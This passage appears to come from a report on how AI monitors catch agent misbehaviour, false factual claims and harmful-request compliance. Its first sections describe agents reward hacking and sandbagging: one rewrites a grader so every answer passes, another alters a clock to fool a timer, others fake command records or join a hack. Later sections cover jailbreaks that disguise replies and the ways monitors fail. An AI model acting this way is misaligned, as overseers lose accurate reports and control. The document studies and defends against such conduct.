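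At a false positive rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking and gives a range of 71–81% for sandbagging. A year earlier, METR's best monitor, also GPT-5, caught 87% of the reward hacking. MALT has only 103 natural examples of reward hacking, so different verdicts on about eleven transcripts would account for the difference, and neither figure is precise enough for choosing between two good monitors.

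Some of the cheating was blatant. OpenAI's o3 model, asked to build a system that solves programming problems, found that it shared a software library with the program that graded it. It rewrote the scoring function so that every answer would pass, and explained this in its reasoning. Every auditor caught it. But in METR's original test, an agent that was supposed to make some code run faster instead altered the computer's clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time. A comment in the code described the trick, but the monitor, o4-mini, gave the transcript a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

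The sandbagging figures deserve less trust than the reward hacking ones. METR found hardly any natural sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag, then had another model edit the reasoning to remove mentions of the instruction. The edited reasoning often still stated the plan outright. When METR hid the reasoning from its monitors, they did worse on sandbagging but about as well on reward hacking, which tends to leave traces in the code. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, in which one team trained five models, some of which underperformed only under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably tell which models were sandbagging, even with access to their internals.

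Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors are not good enough where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is. The reason is that an estimate can allow for the monitor's known errors, even though nobody knows which flags are wrong:

base rate = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

Suppose a monitor with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 8% of 10,000 transcripts. The formula gives (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 4%, so about 400 of the transcripts are bad. The monitor has caught 320 of them, missed 80 and raised 480 false alarms. It is poor at identifying which transcripts are bad, but it is still a decent way to learn whether an agent's behaviour has got worse since last month.

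The same estimate becomes unreliable when the behaviour is very rare. If one transcript in 10,000 is bad, almost everything the monitor flags is a false alarm. If the monitor's actual false positive rate were 5.1% and the operator believed it was 5%, the formula would give a base rate of 0.14%, fourteen times the true rate of 0.01%. Hall and Thompson's conclusion therefore applies to fairly common behaviours. OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, and at a false positive rate of 5%, that ratio occurs only if 3% or 4% of transcripts are bad.

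### Delegating an investigation to AI

After the Hugging Face hack, METR had far too much material to label by hand. Roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI gave METR around 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. Three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. They handed most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. This used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript.

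METR warns that it relied heavily on "often-unreliable AI agents" and probably didn't catch all of their errors. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One of the hackers had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, and had given the code an innocent-sounding description. The analyst that wrote this up did not make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. METR asked a second analyst, running on the same model, to review the incident. It made the account worse by replying that the first may have overstated how concerning the behaviour was.

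GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the agents involved in the hack. METR saw no case of the model lying in its analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

The investigators could spot-check what the analysts reported, which gives some idea of precision. Recall is much harder to judge. A sweep for transcripts in which agents had faked the record of a command found 96, but the investigators then came across several it had missed, including one by the agent that started the message board. METR expects the true number to be somewhat higher, but how much higher is hard to estimate without a labelled sample. Even so, METR thinks an investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time available. It also thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

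### How a measurement goes wrong

A team that can't find enough real harm has to plant examples, and these may be too easy to catch. In *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested one monitor on attacks generated in several ways. The monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on the method. A developer who tested only the easiest set would report a recall of 99.8%, although the same monitor's recall on the hardest set was 77%. A second team can check for this problem by making its own examples, preferably while trying to beat the monitor, and seeing whether recall drops.

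Labels can mislead if they come from a model similar to the monitor, because when both make the same mistake, the test counts the monitor's answer as correct. To detect this, people can relabel a random sample without seeing the model's labels. If the monitor agrees with the labeling model much more often than with the people, its score is inflated.

Models can also approve a test that is faulty in other ways. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) built a benchmark in which an assistant states a personal detail that belongs either to the user or to somebody else. The reply alone was not supposed to reveal which. Two leading models vetted all 40 kinds of detail and judged every one sound. Xu then counted and found that the other person's value was larger or later in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. Chance would produce a split that lopsided about three times in 100,000. A monitor could therefore have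 beaten guessing by distrusting large numbers. After Xu repaired the benchmark, three of the study's main findings no longer held.

A monitor's training data may include the test. METR published 7,179 of its MALT transcripts and withheld the other 3,740, partly for this reason. GPT-5 was already in use when METR released MALT, but later models such as GPT-6 Astra may have trained on the published transcripts. A monitor that trained on them scores higher on published examples than on withheld ones of similar difficulty. An operator without a withheld set can write new examples after the monitor's training has ended.

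Harms that nobody knew to label are the hardest to detect. The test counts such outputs as harmless, so a monitor scores worse for flagging them and better for letting them through. Because METR's reviewers were reading the transcripts, they found behaviours they had not planned for, such as answers written directly into the code, and added labels for them. An operator can likewise read a sample of the outputs that the monitor passed and a sample of the apparent false alarms, some of which may be real harms.

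Reading passed outputs works only for fairly common harms. In the example with a million outputs, the monitor missed five harmful ones among the nearly 990,000 it let through, so a reviewer would have to read about 198,000 of those, on average, to find one. For rare harms, operators need planted examples and records of past incidents, though both have faults. OpenAI combines recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current traffic for its internal monitors, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

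Even a sound measurement goes out of date as producers change. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracks the properties that make it possible to catch an agent misbehaving, using UK AISI's tests of new models before release. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. An operator who upgrades the producer should therefore measure recall again on the new model's outputs, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

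## Checking factual claims

How hard it is to check a factual claim depends mostly on whether the monitor has the document the claim is supposed to come from. With the document, the monitor only has to compare two texts instead of recalling the answer or looking it up.

### Checking against a source

When the monitor has the source, the answers to the four questions are fairly encouraging. A passage that supports or contradicts the claim is a short witness. A claim that appears nowhere in the source has no such witness, but the source is finite, so the monitor can read all of it. Anyone with both texts can see the error, and spotting it takes little outside knowledge. The error is usually an honest mistake, so nobody is trying to hide it.

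Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGuard*, illustrate two kinds of error with a news item about Apple, whose shares had reached a record high after strong international sales. One claim, that the shares fell sharply, contradicts the item. The other, that demand for the iPhone X in emerging markets helped cause the record, may well be true, but the item doesn't mention that phone. Grounded checkers normally flag both, so a flag means that the source doesn't support the claim, not necessarily that the claim is false.

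A checker can split an answer into claims, find the passages that bear on each one, and judge whether those passages support it. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives an example from a summary of a broadcast interview. According to the summary, some airlines argue that weather and labour problems are beyond their control, but experts disagree. That sentence contains four claims, because the airlines make the argument about two problems and the experts are said to reject it for both. In the interview, one speaker reports the airlines' argument, and another accepts the excuse about weather but rejects the one about labour. The interview therefore doesn't support the claim that experts disagree about weather, and a checker has to combine the two speakers' remarks to notice this.

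Splitting a sentence into separate claims costs money, because a sentence typically yields two to four claims and each needs its own check. Tang and colleagues found no clear benefit from splitting. It raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by 0.3 points and lowered that of their own small checker by 1.4 points.

Splitting a longer passage into sentences looks more useful. In one set of news summaries, averaging about three sentences each, people labeled only whole summaries. The system described in *GauntletScore* caught 33 of the 57 bad summaries, while one of its component models, which was given each summary whole, caught 21. Many of the extra catches came from checking one sentence at a time, which isolated a single wrong detail. With only 57 bad summaries, the size of the gain is uncertain.

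The middle step, finding the passage, can fail on long documents. Some small checkers can't read a long document at once, so they judge a claim against one piece at a time. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) imposed this limit on a checker that didn't need it, giving it pieces of about 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They looked at claims whose wording drew on more than one piece, so no single piece contained all the evidence. On 8 of 11 datasets, the checker changed its verdict from "supported" to "unsupported" for more than 10% of these claims.

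### How a small checker learned the job

In 2024 people often used a large model such as GPT-4 to judge every claim, which quickly became expensive. Tang and colleagues cite a set of biographies of 110 to 150 words that each contain 26 to 41 separate facts. Comparing each fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography.

A model with 770 million parameters, trained to check factual claims, scored 74.7% balanced accuracy across ten datasets, against 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking all 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4.

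The difficulty was finding training data. People had labelled too few real errors to train on, and most existing examples were too simple, so Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 write new ones. One of their two methods starts from a claim that a person wrote:

1. A model splits the claim into separate facts. Suppose one of them is that Ada's brother is a surgeon.
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences that prove the fact only in combination, such as "Ada's only brother is Tom" and "Tom works as a surgeon".
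3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all of these sentences. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document but leaves out one of the sentences, say the one about Tom's job. After a check that the remaining sentences don't imply the fact anyway, this becomes an example of an unsupported claim.

The small model therefore gets the same claim with two similar documents and opposite labels, so it can't succeed by detecting that a document is broadly about Ada's family.

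The other method starts from a human-written document. GPT-4 summarises part of it in one sentence. The researchers then delete sentences from that part one at a time, checking each time whether the summary still follows from what remains. This gives the model more realistic documents to train on.

The two methods produced 14,000 examples, and Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from an existing collection to train their best model. An earlier checker, AlignScore, had been trained on 4.7 million examples and scored 70.4%. Further training on just the 14,000 new ones raised its score to 72.7%, so a small number of well-chosen examples helped a good deal on this task. The new examples also moved most of the cost of using the large model from every check to a single round of training.

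### Small and large checkers compared

LLM-AggreFact, the collection of test sets that Tang and colleagues assembled, has become the standard benchmark for grounded claims. It now has eleven datasets, and its test portion contains 29,320 human-labelled claims. *GauntletScore* gives the leading scores as of 15 November 2026, and Bergeron and colleagues give scores for older models of many sizes.

| Checker | Kind | Parameters | Balanced accuracy |
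|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | general model | 1 billion | 50.3% |
| Qwen3 | general model | 4 billion | 73.8% |
| HalluGuard | Qwen3 trained for checking | 4 billion | 75.7% |
| MiniCheck, later version | trained for checking | 7 billion | 77.4% |
| Nimble v4 | decision model | 9 billion | 77.8% |
| Nimble v4 Max | decision model | 27 billion | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | general model | 405 billion | 74.4% |
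| GPT-4o | general model | undisclosed | 75.9% |
| GauntletScore | combination of three models | undisclosed | 79.5% |

(A decision model answers a yes-or-no question with a probability instead of writing text.)

The smallest general model in the table scores at about chance. Above that level, training matters more than size. The four-billion-parameter HalluGuard outscores a general model a hundred times larger, while tripling the size of Nimble raises its score by less than two points.

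Genstrata, the company that sells GauntletScore, also tested one of the system's components alone, an unnamed current frontier model. On a sample of 2,992 claims, this model scored 79.6% and the full system 80.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the system's overall score is about two points wide, so the order of the top few entries means little. The test labels are public, so any of these models may have seen them in training.

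Systems with similar scores can make different errors. On that sample, the system's two cheaper components caught about 67% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 11% of the supported ones. The frontier model caught 80% and wrongly flagged 20%. Some of the difference in recall may come from how strict each model is at the threshold of 0.5, which all of them used. An operator could make the cheaper components stricter by changing the threshold.

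The checkers also disagree about which claims to flag. Godbole and Jia compared GPT-4 Turbo with the seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, whose scores were about a point apart. On 5 of 14 datasets, the two checkers agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them had flagged. A developer studying a product's errors may therefore find different problems depending on which checker they use.

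### Wrong labels or hard claims?

GPT-4 scored 75.3% on the original ten datasets, and the best systems of November 2026 score 79.5% on eleven. That is surprisingly little progress for two years in which models got much better at almost everything else. The remaining claims may be very hard to judge, or errors in the human labels may prevent any system from scoring much higher.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 claims, mostly from LLM-AggreFact. They had four large models judge every claim. When at least one model disagreed with the human label, three other models judged whether its reasons were sound. People then reviewed the 344 cases that passed this test and found that 117 labels (6.7% of all 1,749) were wrong and 159 claims (9.1%) were ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, a football article mentions "United" while the claim mentions the "Red Devils".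 Both names refer to Manchester United, but an annotator who doesn't follow football might not know that.

Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous claims and scored the checkers again. They used macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the two labels and averages the results. The score of OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4, and that of the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck rose from 73.4 to 81.2. MiniCheck had been slightly ahead of o1 and was now four points behind. The bad labels had therefore lowered every score and obscured the larger model's advantage.

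The correction may somewhat exaggerate that advantage. Reviewers checked only claims where a large model's answer differed from the label, so wrong labels that matched all the large models' answers stayed in the data. Seo and colleagues excluded the four models used to select the cases from the comparison, but two of those were from OpenAI, and o1, another OpenAI model, may give similar answers.

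Bad labels probably explain a good part of why scores have barely changed on ExpertQA, a dataset of answers to questions that experts wrote. GPT-4 scored 59.2% on it in 2024, and the leading published systems of November 2026 score between 59.0% and 60.6%, hardly better than guessing. In the sample of Seo and colleagues, 50 ExpertQA claims were labelled "unsupported" before the review and only 29 after it.

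Some claims are harder for small checkers, however. With a few worked examples in its prompt, o1 beat the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck by only about three points on the corrected LLM-AggreFact claims. The gap was about ten points on claims that require several steps of reasoning, and nearly sixteen (75.1 to 59.3) on CoverBench, a dataset that includes financial tables and other complex formats. Seo and colleagues then trained a different small model, with eight billion parameters, with and without 25,000 artificial examples of multi-step claims. The extra examples raised its CoverBench score from 58.5 to 66.0, still about nine points below o1.

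Checkers can also fail on claims that look easy. In summaries and long answers, the checkers that Godbole and Jia tested caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their wording from the source. They also tended to reject correct claims that paraphrased it heavily. Their verdicts seem to depend too much on matching words. This is a problem because a strong producer's mistake may well be one wrong detail in an otherwise faithful sentence, such as 1923 instead of 1932.

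### How much a flag is worth

Strong producers still make such mistakes often enough for checking to be worthwhile. The hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% mentioned earlier come from Vectara's leaderboard for document summaries. *GauntletScore* took them from the table of 22 October 2026, and they cover the latest models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%, below all four. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 12.1%, while its much older Gemini 2.5 Pro had 7.0%. So a company that upgrades its producer can't assume that summaries will become more faithful.

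The leaderboard has relied on Vectara's own hallucination detector to calculate these rates, so the detector's mistakes affect them, as Tamber, Bao and colleagues explain in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. The distortion can be large. On one set of interview summaries, Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the room for improvement by 12.3 points, while a small checker with the same balanced accuracy overestimated it by 11.2. Vectara has also replaced its original test documents with a larger and harder set, so the recent rates aren't comparable with its earlier ones.

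Errors are fairly common here, so a monitor's flags are much more likely to be correct than in the earlier example of a harm that occurs once in 10,000 outputs. The largest dataset in LLM-AggreFact, RAGTruth, has 16,371 test claims, of which 1,269 (7.8%) are unsupported. On these claims, one of GauntletScore's cheap components has a recall of 78.9% and a false positive rate of 7.3%. It catches about 1,001 unsupported claims, misses 268 and raises about 1,102 false alarms, so its precision is 48%. The full system catches about 1,152 but raises about 2,280 false alarms, so its precision is only 34%. It still has higher balanced accuracy, because that measure gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims even though supported claims are much more common.

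These figures apply to single claims, and a long answer contains many. If an answer makes 30 correct claims and each has an independent 7.3% chance of a false flag, the chance that none is flagged is only about 10%. A monitor that blocks any answer with a flagged claim would block nearly all long answers. It would do better to mark the doubtful sentences and let the user or the producer recheck them.

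Cheap checkers can also confirm some claims with confidence. GauntletScore's two cheap components both gave 5,911 of the 29,320 benchmark claims a high-confidence rating of "supported", which was correct 98.7% of the time. The frontier model still had to check the other four-fifths, though Genstrata had tuned the system to prioritize accuracy over low cost.

### Checking from memory

Without a source, the answers to the four questions are less favorable. A witness may exist, but only outside the conversation. A wrong birthday looks just like a right one, so the monitor needs to know the fact, and a small model can store fewer facts than a large one. It still helps that the producer usually isn't hiding anything.

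Someone who can't name the capital of Australia may still recognise "Canberra" as the right answer. Psychologists call the first ability recall (unrelated to a monitor's recall) and the second recognition. Kalai and colleagues proved a bound that links the two in a language model. Davidson and colleagues tracked how both abilities develop, using facts they invented so that no model could have been trained on them before.

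The researchers wrote 25 facts in each of six categories, such as politics and medicine, with ten training sentences for each fact. One fact was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained two models from each of four families (Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama), one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion. During training, they repeatedly asked each model to name the cure, to confirm the right cure and to reject a wrong one. The training text contained only statements and none of these questions.

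All eight models learned to recognize correct answers before they could produce them. For a while, a model could judge proposed answers much better than chance but produce almost no correct answers itself. The larger models learned faster, and the gap between the two abilities usually closed with enough training, although the smaller Phi model never fully closed it. The loss, the usual measure of training progress, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

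Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts to see what they would forget. The models' ability to name the invented answers collapsed. Their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off, at a higher level in the larger models. A monitor may therefore be able to judge claims about some facts that it can no longer state.

In the last experiment, models retrained on a new answer still accepted the old one as well. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. It arises because the new training text contained nothing to show that the old answer was now wrong. News often has a similar gap, since a reporter writing about a company's new chief executive may not mention that the previous one no longer has the job. A monitor in this state would approve an answer that names either executive.

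Deployed models show traces of the same problem. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 whether a song had held a particular position in the American charts in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held that position a week earlier or later than at rejecting another song from the top ten.

When asked for basketball scores from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When asked to check a proposed score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If two friends propose different scores and one is right, the model will accept only the right score in about 70% of cases and only the wrong score in about 2%. In the rest, it will accept both or neither. Asking the model to judge the two proposals is clearly better than asking it for the score.

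It is less impressive as a monitor, with a recall of 88% and a false positive rate of 20%. Suppose a producer gets 90 of 100 such scores right. The monitor would flag about 9 of the 10 wrong scores and 18 of the right ones, so two-thirds of its flags would be false alarms. GPT-5.4 is also not a small model. Asking it to reason for longer did not meaningfully change its overall judging accuracy, presumably because more reasoning doesn't supply a missing fact.

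The smaller versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 were worse than the larger ones, especially at rejecting false statements, which is what a monitor is for. They kept more of the ability to accept true statements. The smallest version of GPT-5.4 often declined to state obscure facts, which is sensible when it doesn't know them, but it was less cautious when judging somebody else's statement.

Two limits of Kalai's bound apply here too: the same model names and judges the answers, and the false answers aren't a producer's real mistakes. A small monitor usually knows less than the producer it checks, so it can probably catch errors about well-known facts but may not know enough to judge claims about obscure ones. It may also share the producer's misconceptions. A monitor from another company helps less than one might hope. Even on share prices, where the OpenAI and Google models were each right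 more than 90% of the time, they were wrong together over twice as often as chance would predict.

### Checking by search

A monitor can turn an unsourced claim into a grounded one by finding a source. It writes a search query, fetches a few documents and compares the claim with each. The claim passes if at least one document supports it, the rule Tang and colleagues use.

Each step adds errors. Suppose the search finds a suitable page for 80% of true claims, and the checker recognises the support on that page 90% of the time. Then only 72% of true claims pass for the right reason, and the monitor may flag the other 28%. Fetching more pages makes it more likely that one contains the evidence, but it also gives a false claim more chances to pass. If the checker wrongly accepts 5% of irrelevant pages as support, and its errors are independent, a false claim has a 23% chance of passing after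 five pages.

The claim must also make sense by itself. A search for "he won it twice" is useless until someone fills in who won what. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite such sentences using the text around them. The rewriting did not improve accuracy when the right documents were already at hand, and it lowered their small checker's score by 0.6 points. They still expect rewriting to matter when a system has to find the documents.

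LLM-AggreFact tests only the last step of such systems, because it supplies the documents. Its dataset closest to checking by search, FactCheck-GPT, pairs a chatbot's claims with evidence that someone retrieved afterwards. The leading systems score 77% to 81% on it. The evidence doesn't support 1,190 of the 1,566 test claims, but the labels don't distinguish false claims from those for which the search brought back the wrong page. GauntletScore normally searches the web and public records too, but Genstrata switched this off for the benchmark, so the published score doesn't measure how well it searches.

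Search works best when a complete index exists. "There is no such court case" is an absence claim, but one lookup settles it if an index lists every decision of the court. A general web search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, since a real but obscure article may not appear in the results. Invented citations have become common in legal filings. *GauntletScore* cites a public database that listed 2,292 court cases involving AI-fabricated or suspect material in November 2026. In one of them, eight of the nine citations from a law firm's AI tool were fictitious. A simple program with access to the index could have caught all eight without a language model.

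Confirming that a source exists doesn't show whether it has been described correctly. Genstrata once sent an AI-drafted message that credited a lawyer with an appeal decision. The decision was real, but the lawyer had only written about it, not worked on the case. To notice the error, a checker would have to know or find out who argued the appeal.

### Five claims about a bridge

Suppose an assistant has an inspection report on the bridge from the earlier example and writes this paragraph:

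> The bridge opened in 1932. Its traffic has roughly doubled since 1990. It is the oldest steel arch bridge in the county. Hollis and Reyes (2019) found that bridges of this type rarely crack in their first hundred years. With new joints, it will be safe for another twenty years.

The report gives the opening year on its first page. A table near the end gives daily traffic as 21,000 vehicles in 1990 and 41,500 last year. The other three claims aren't in the report, and the assistant made up the article by Hollis and Reyes.

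| Claim | What would settle it | Who or what can check it |
|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1932 | One sentence in the report | A small monitor |
| Traffic has roughly doubled | Two numbers in a table and a division | A small monitor with a calculator |
| It is the oldest of its type in the county | A complete register of the county's bridges | A search |
| Hollis and Reyes found that cracks are rare | The article, if it exists | A search, then someone to read it |
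| It will be safe for twenty years | An assessment of the structure | An engineer |

The second claim is riskier than it looks because it involves arithmetic, and Rao and colleagues' checker was close to guessing on such claims. It is safer to have the monitor copy out the two numbers and let a program divide them. The result is 1.98, and someone still has to decide whether that counts as "roughly doubled".

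A small monitor that has only the report should flag the last three claims, but it can't tell that one of them relies on an invented article while another may be true. If the operator has told the assistant to use only the report, this doesn't matter, because the assistant can delete all three. The invented citation is then one of the easiest errors to catch, because the monitor only has to check whether the report mentions the article, not whether the article exists.

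If the assistant is allowed to add background, the flagged claims still have to be checked. Finding an older steel arch bridge in a register would refute the third claim, while finding none would support it only if the register is complete. A search of journal databases would probably find no match for the citation, which would be good evidence that it was invented. A small monitor working from memory would have much less evidence, because the names, year and finding are all plausible. Small models also tend to accept claims put to them.

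A search can settle the fifth claim only if an engineer has already assessed the bridge. If the report had contained such an assessment, the claim would have been as easy to check as the opening year. However, the monitor would have confirmed only what the engineer wrote, without establishing whether it was correct.

### What checking claim by claim misses

Now suppose the report also records cracks in two of the main supports, and the assistant's paragraph leaves them out. A monitor that checks the paragraph claim by claim won't notice, because none of the claims mention the supports. To catch the omission, it would have to start from the report and judge what a reader needs to know. An operator can help by listing things that every summary must mention, such as damage and weight limits, because checking a summary against a list is much easier.

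True sentences can also mislead in combination. If a text says "An inspector examined the bridge in March. The council closed it in April," most readers will conclude that the inspector found something dangerous, even if the council closed the bridge for a film shoot. Splitting the text into separate claims removes the connection that misleads. A model that reads the whole passage is more likely to notice it, but may overlook a wrong digit. When someone arranges true statements this way on purpose, the case belongs under manipulative persuasion.

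A grounded check can also be wrong when its source is wrong. If the report misprints the opening year, the check passes a summary that repeats the misprint and flags one that corrects it. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025) stress the need for validated evidence in *Hallucination to Truth*, a review of 64 papers on fact-checking with language models. Counting how many pages agree is a poor substitute for validation, because many may have copied the same press release. GauntletScore's rules count evidence with a shared origin only once, which helps when the system can trace that origin.

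Tracing a claim to its source may become harder. Davidson and colleagues point out that systems which look up their facts rely more and more on text written by language models. A producer's mistake could end up on a web page that a checker later finds and treats as evidence for the same mistake. An adversary can do this deliberately by publishing a page that supports a false claim, and a small monitor that finds the page will correctly report that it matches the claim.

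## Checking for compliance with harmful requests

People who want a model's help with a poison or a cyberattack usually word the request to get past its refusals, whereas most false claims are accidental. So of the four questions, the one about hiding has an answer that is unfavorable for checking.

The harm in a reply is usually visible in its text. A chemist, for example, can tell from a few lines that an openly harmful reply describes a workable synthesis. But a disguised reply may make sense only when read with the request, and the text can't prove that someone asking how to break into a network has its owner's permission. A monitor needs very little knowledge to notice that a conversation is about nerve agents, but a lot to judge whether the instructions would work.

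### Recognising the topic and judging the help

To explain how to make a dangerous compound, a model has to know the ingredients, the order of the steps and what commonly goes wrong, whereas a monitor can recognise the topic from vocabulary alone. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, trained a classifier that only counts words and pairs of words. It separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 when they were similar to its training data, but 0.75 when harmful requests were reworded to sound innocent and harmless ones to sound alarming.

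Blocking a whole topic also blocks much legitimate work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug whose developers first had to isolate toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it could not yet reliably identify the dangerous ones. By August it had rewritten the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier, which cut blocked biology requests by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

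In cybersecurity, even an expert may be unable to tell from the text whether an AI has complied with a harmful request, because professional testers also break into systems, steal passwords and write exploits. They do this with the owner's agreement, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Anthropic notes that the two cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. It blocks such requests on Fable 5 until it has better ways of allowing access only to people it knows.

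It is hard to judge whether a reply helps with a harmful request, even with a reference answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited people to attack a guarded model and had to decide which attacks to reward. They had an unrestricted model answer each dangerous question, turned its answers into a list of key points, and had another model count how many of those points appeared in the reply an attacker obtained. Attackers learned to score well by getting very long replies, which covered many points simply because of their length. Sharma and colleagues think many high-scoring replies were much less useful than an unrestricted model's.

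A monitor can avoid some of these judgments by blocking requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier then reaches only material of little danger, but the extra blocking annoys legitimate users. To reduce the annoyance, Anthropic passes blocked requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Within weeks, Amazon researchers reported a way past the cybersecurity classifier. A retrained version blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more ordinary coding.

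### What the monitor reads

A monitor that reads the request can stop the producer before it writes anything. But it has to predict what the reply will contain, and an indirect request may look harmless until the producer answers it in full. A monitor that reads the reply can check the harmful material itself. Using both is better than using the request alone. On a sample of the attacks that Sharma and colleagues collected, 14% succeeded against a model with only its own safety training, 2% when a classifier also checked the request, and 0.5% when a second classifier checked the reply.

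Checking the request and the reply separately still leaves a gap, because an attacker can ask the producer to disguise its reply in a way that only someone who has read the request can undo. Such attacks also make the producer less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks that scatter the request and disguise the reply. The producer's accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under the other. The difference suggests that a determined attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

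Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the request together with the reply as the producer generates it. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it drew reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against separate classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The second rate is less than half the first, but with so few successes, a difference at least this large in the exchange classifier's favour would appear about one time in four even if the two systems were equally strong. The exchange classifier also needed about 50% more compute, because it used a larger model to read the replies.

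Checking outputs one at a time cannot detect harm that a user assembles from several innocent-looking requests. This is one reason Anthropic stores all traffic from its strongest models for 30 days.

### Guard models, written policies and probes

The usual monitor for compliance with harmful requests is a guard model, a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Real attacks are too rare to supply enough training data, so Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a model generate requests and replies of each kind. They then translated and paraphrased these examples and combined them with known jailbreaks. When the rules change, the same process can produce new training data.

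Another option is to give a general model a written policy and ask whether a text breaks it, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard does. The operator can change the rules by editing a page of text, which is useful when the rules are new or specific to one company, but a general model usually costs more per check. Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with a larger model that they had only instructed to look for harm. The trained classifiers blocked more attacks, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less.

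A probe reads the producer's activations instead of its text. Activations are long lists of numbers that the producer computes as it processes each token. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the token if the total is high enough. The producer computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters. Only someone with access to the producer's internals can use a probe, and each new producer needs a new one.

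### Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that put safety far ahead of convenience. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it, and nobody found one method that got reasonably detailed answers to all ten dangerous questions. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version from 2025 was practical to use, and its 2026 successor needs far less compute.

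| | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Separate classifiers for request and reply | A probe on everything, then a classifier for the 5.5% of traffic the probe flags |
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals on ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without it | 0.05% |
| Result against attacks | Blocked 95% of simulated attacks (14% without it) | One serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts by people |

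Checking in two stages saves compute. The probe can flag liberally because a false alarm only leads to a second check. The final decision is based on an average of the probe's and the classifier's scores, weighted nearly equally.

Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but this overstates the new design's contribution. The version of the older design that Cunningham and colleagues used for comparison refused only 0.073% of traffic, and a two-stage version without the probe refused 0.036%. The probe mainly reduced the computation needed, to about an eighth of that two-stage version's. Even at a refusal rate of 0.05%, if one request in 10,000 is harmful, at least four in five refusals are of harmless requests.

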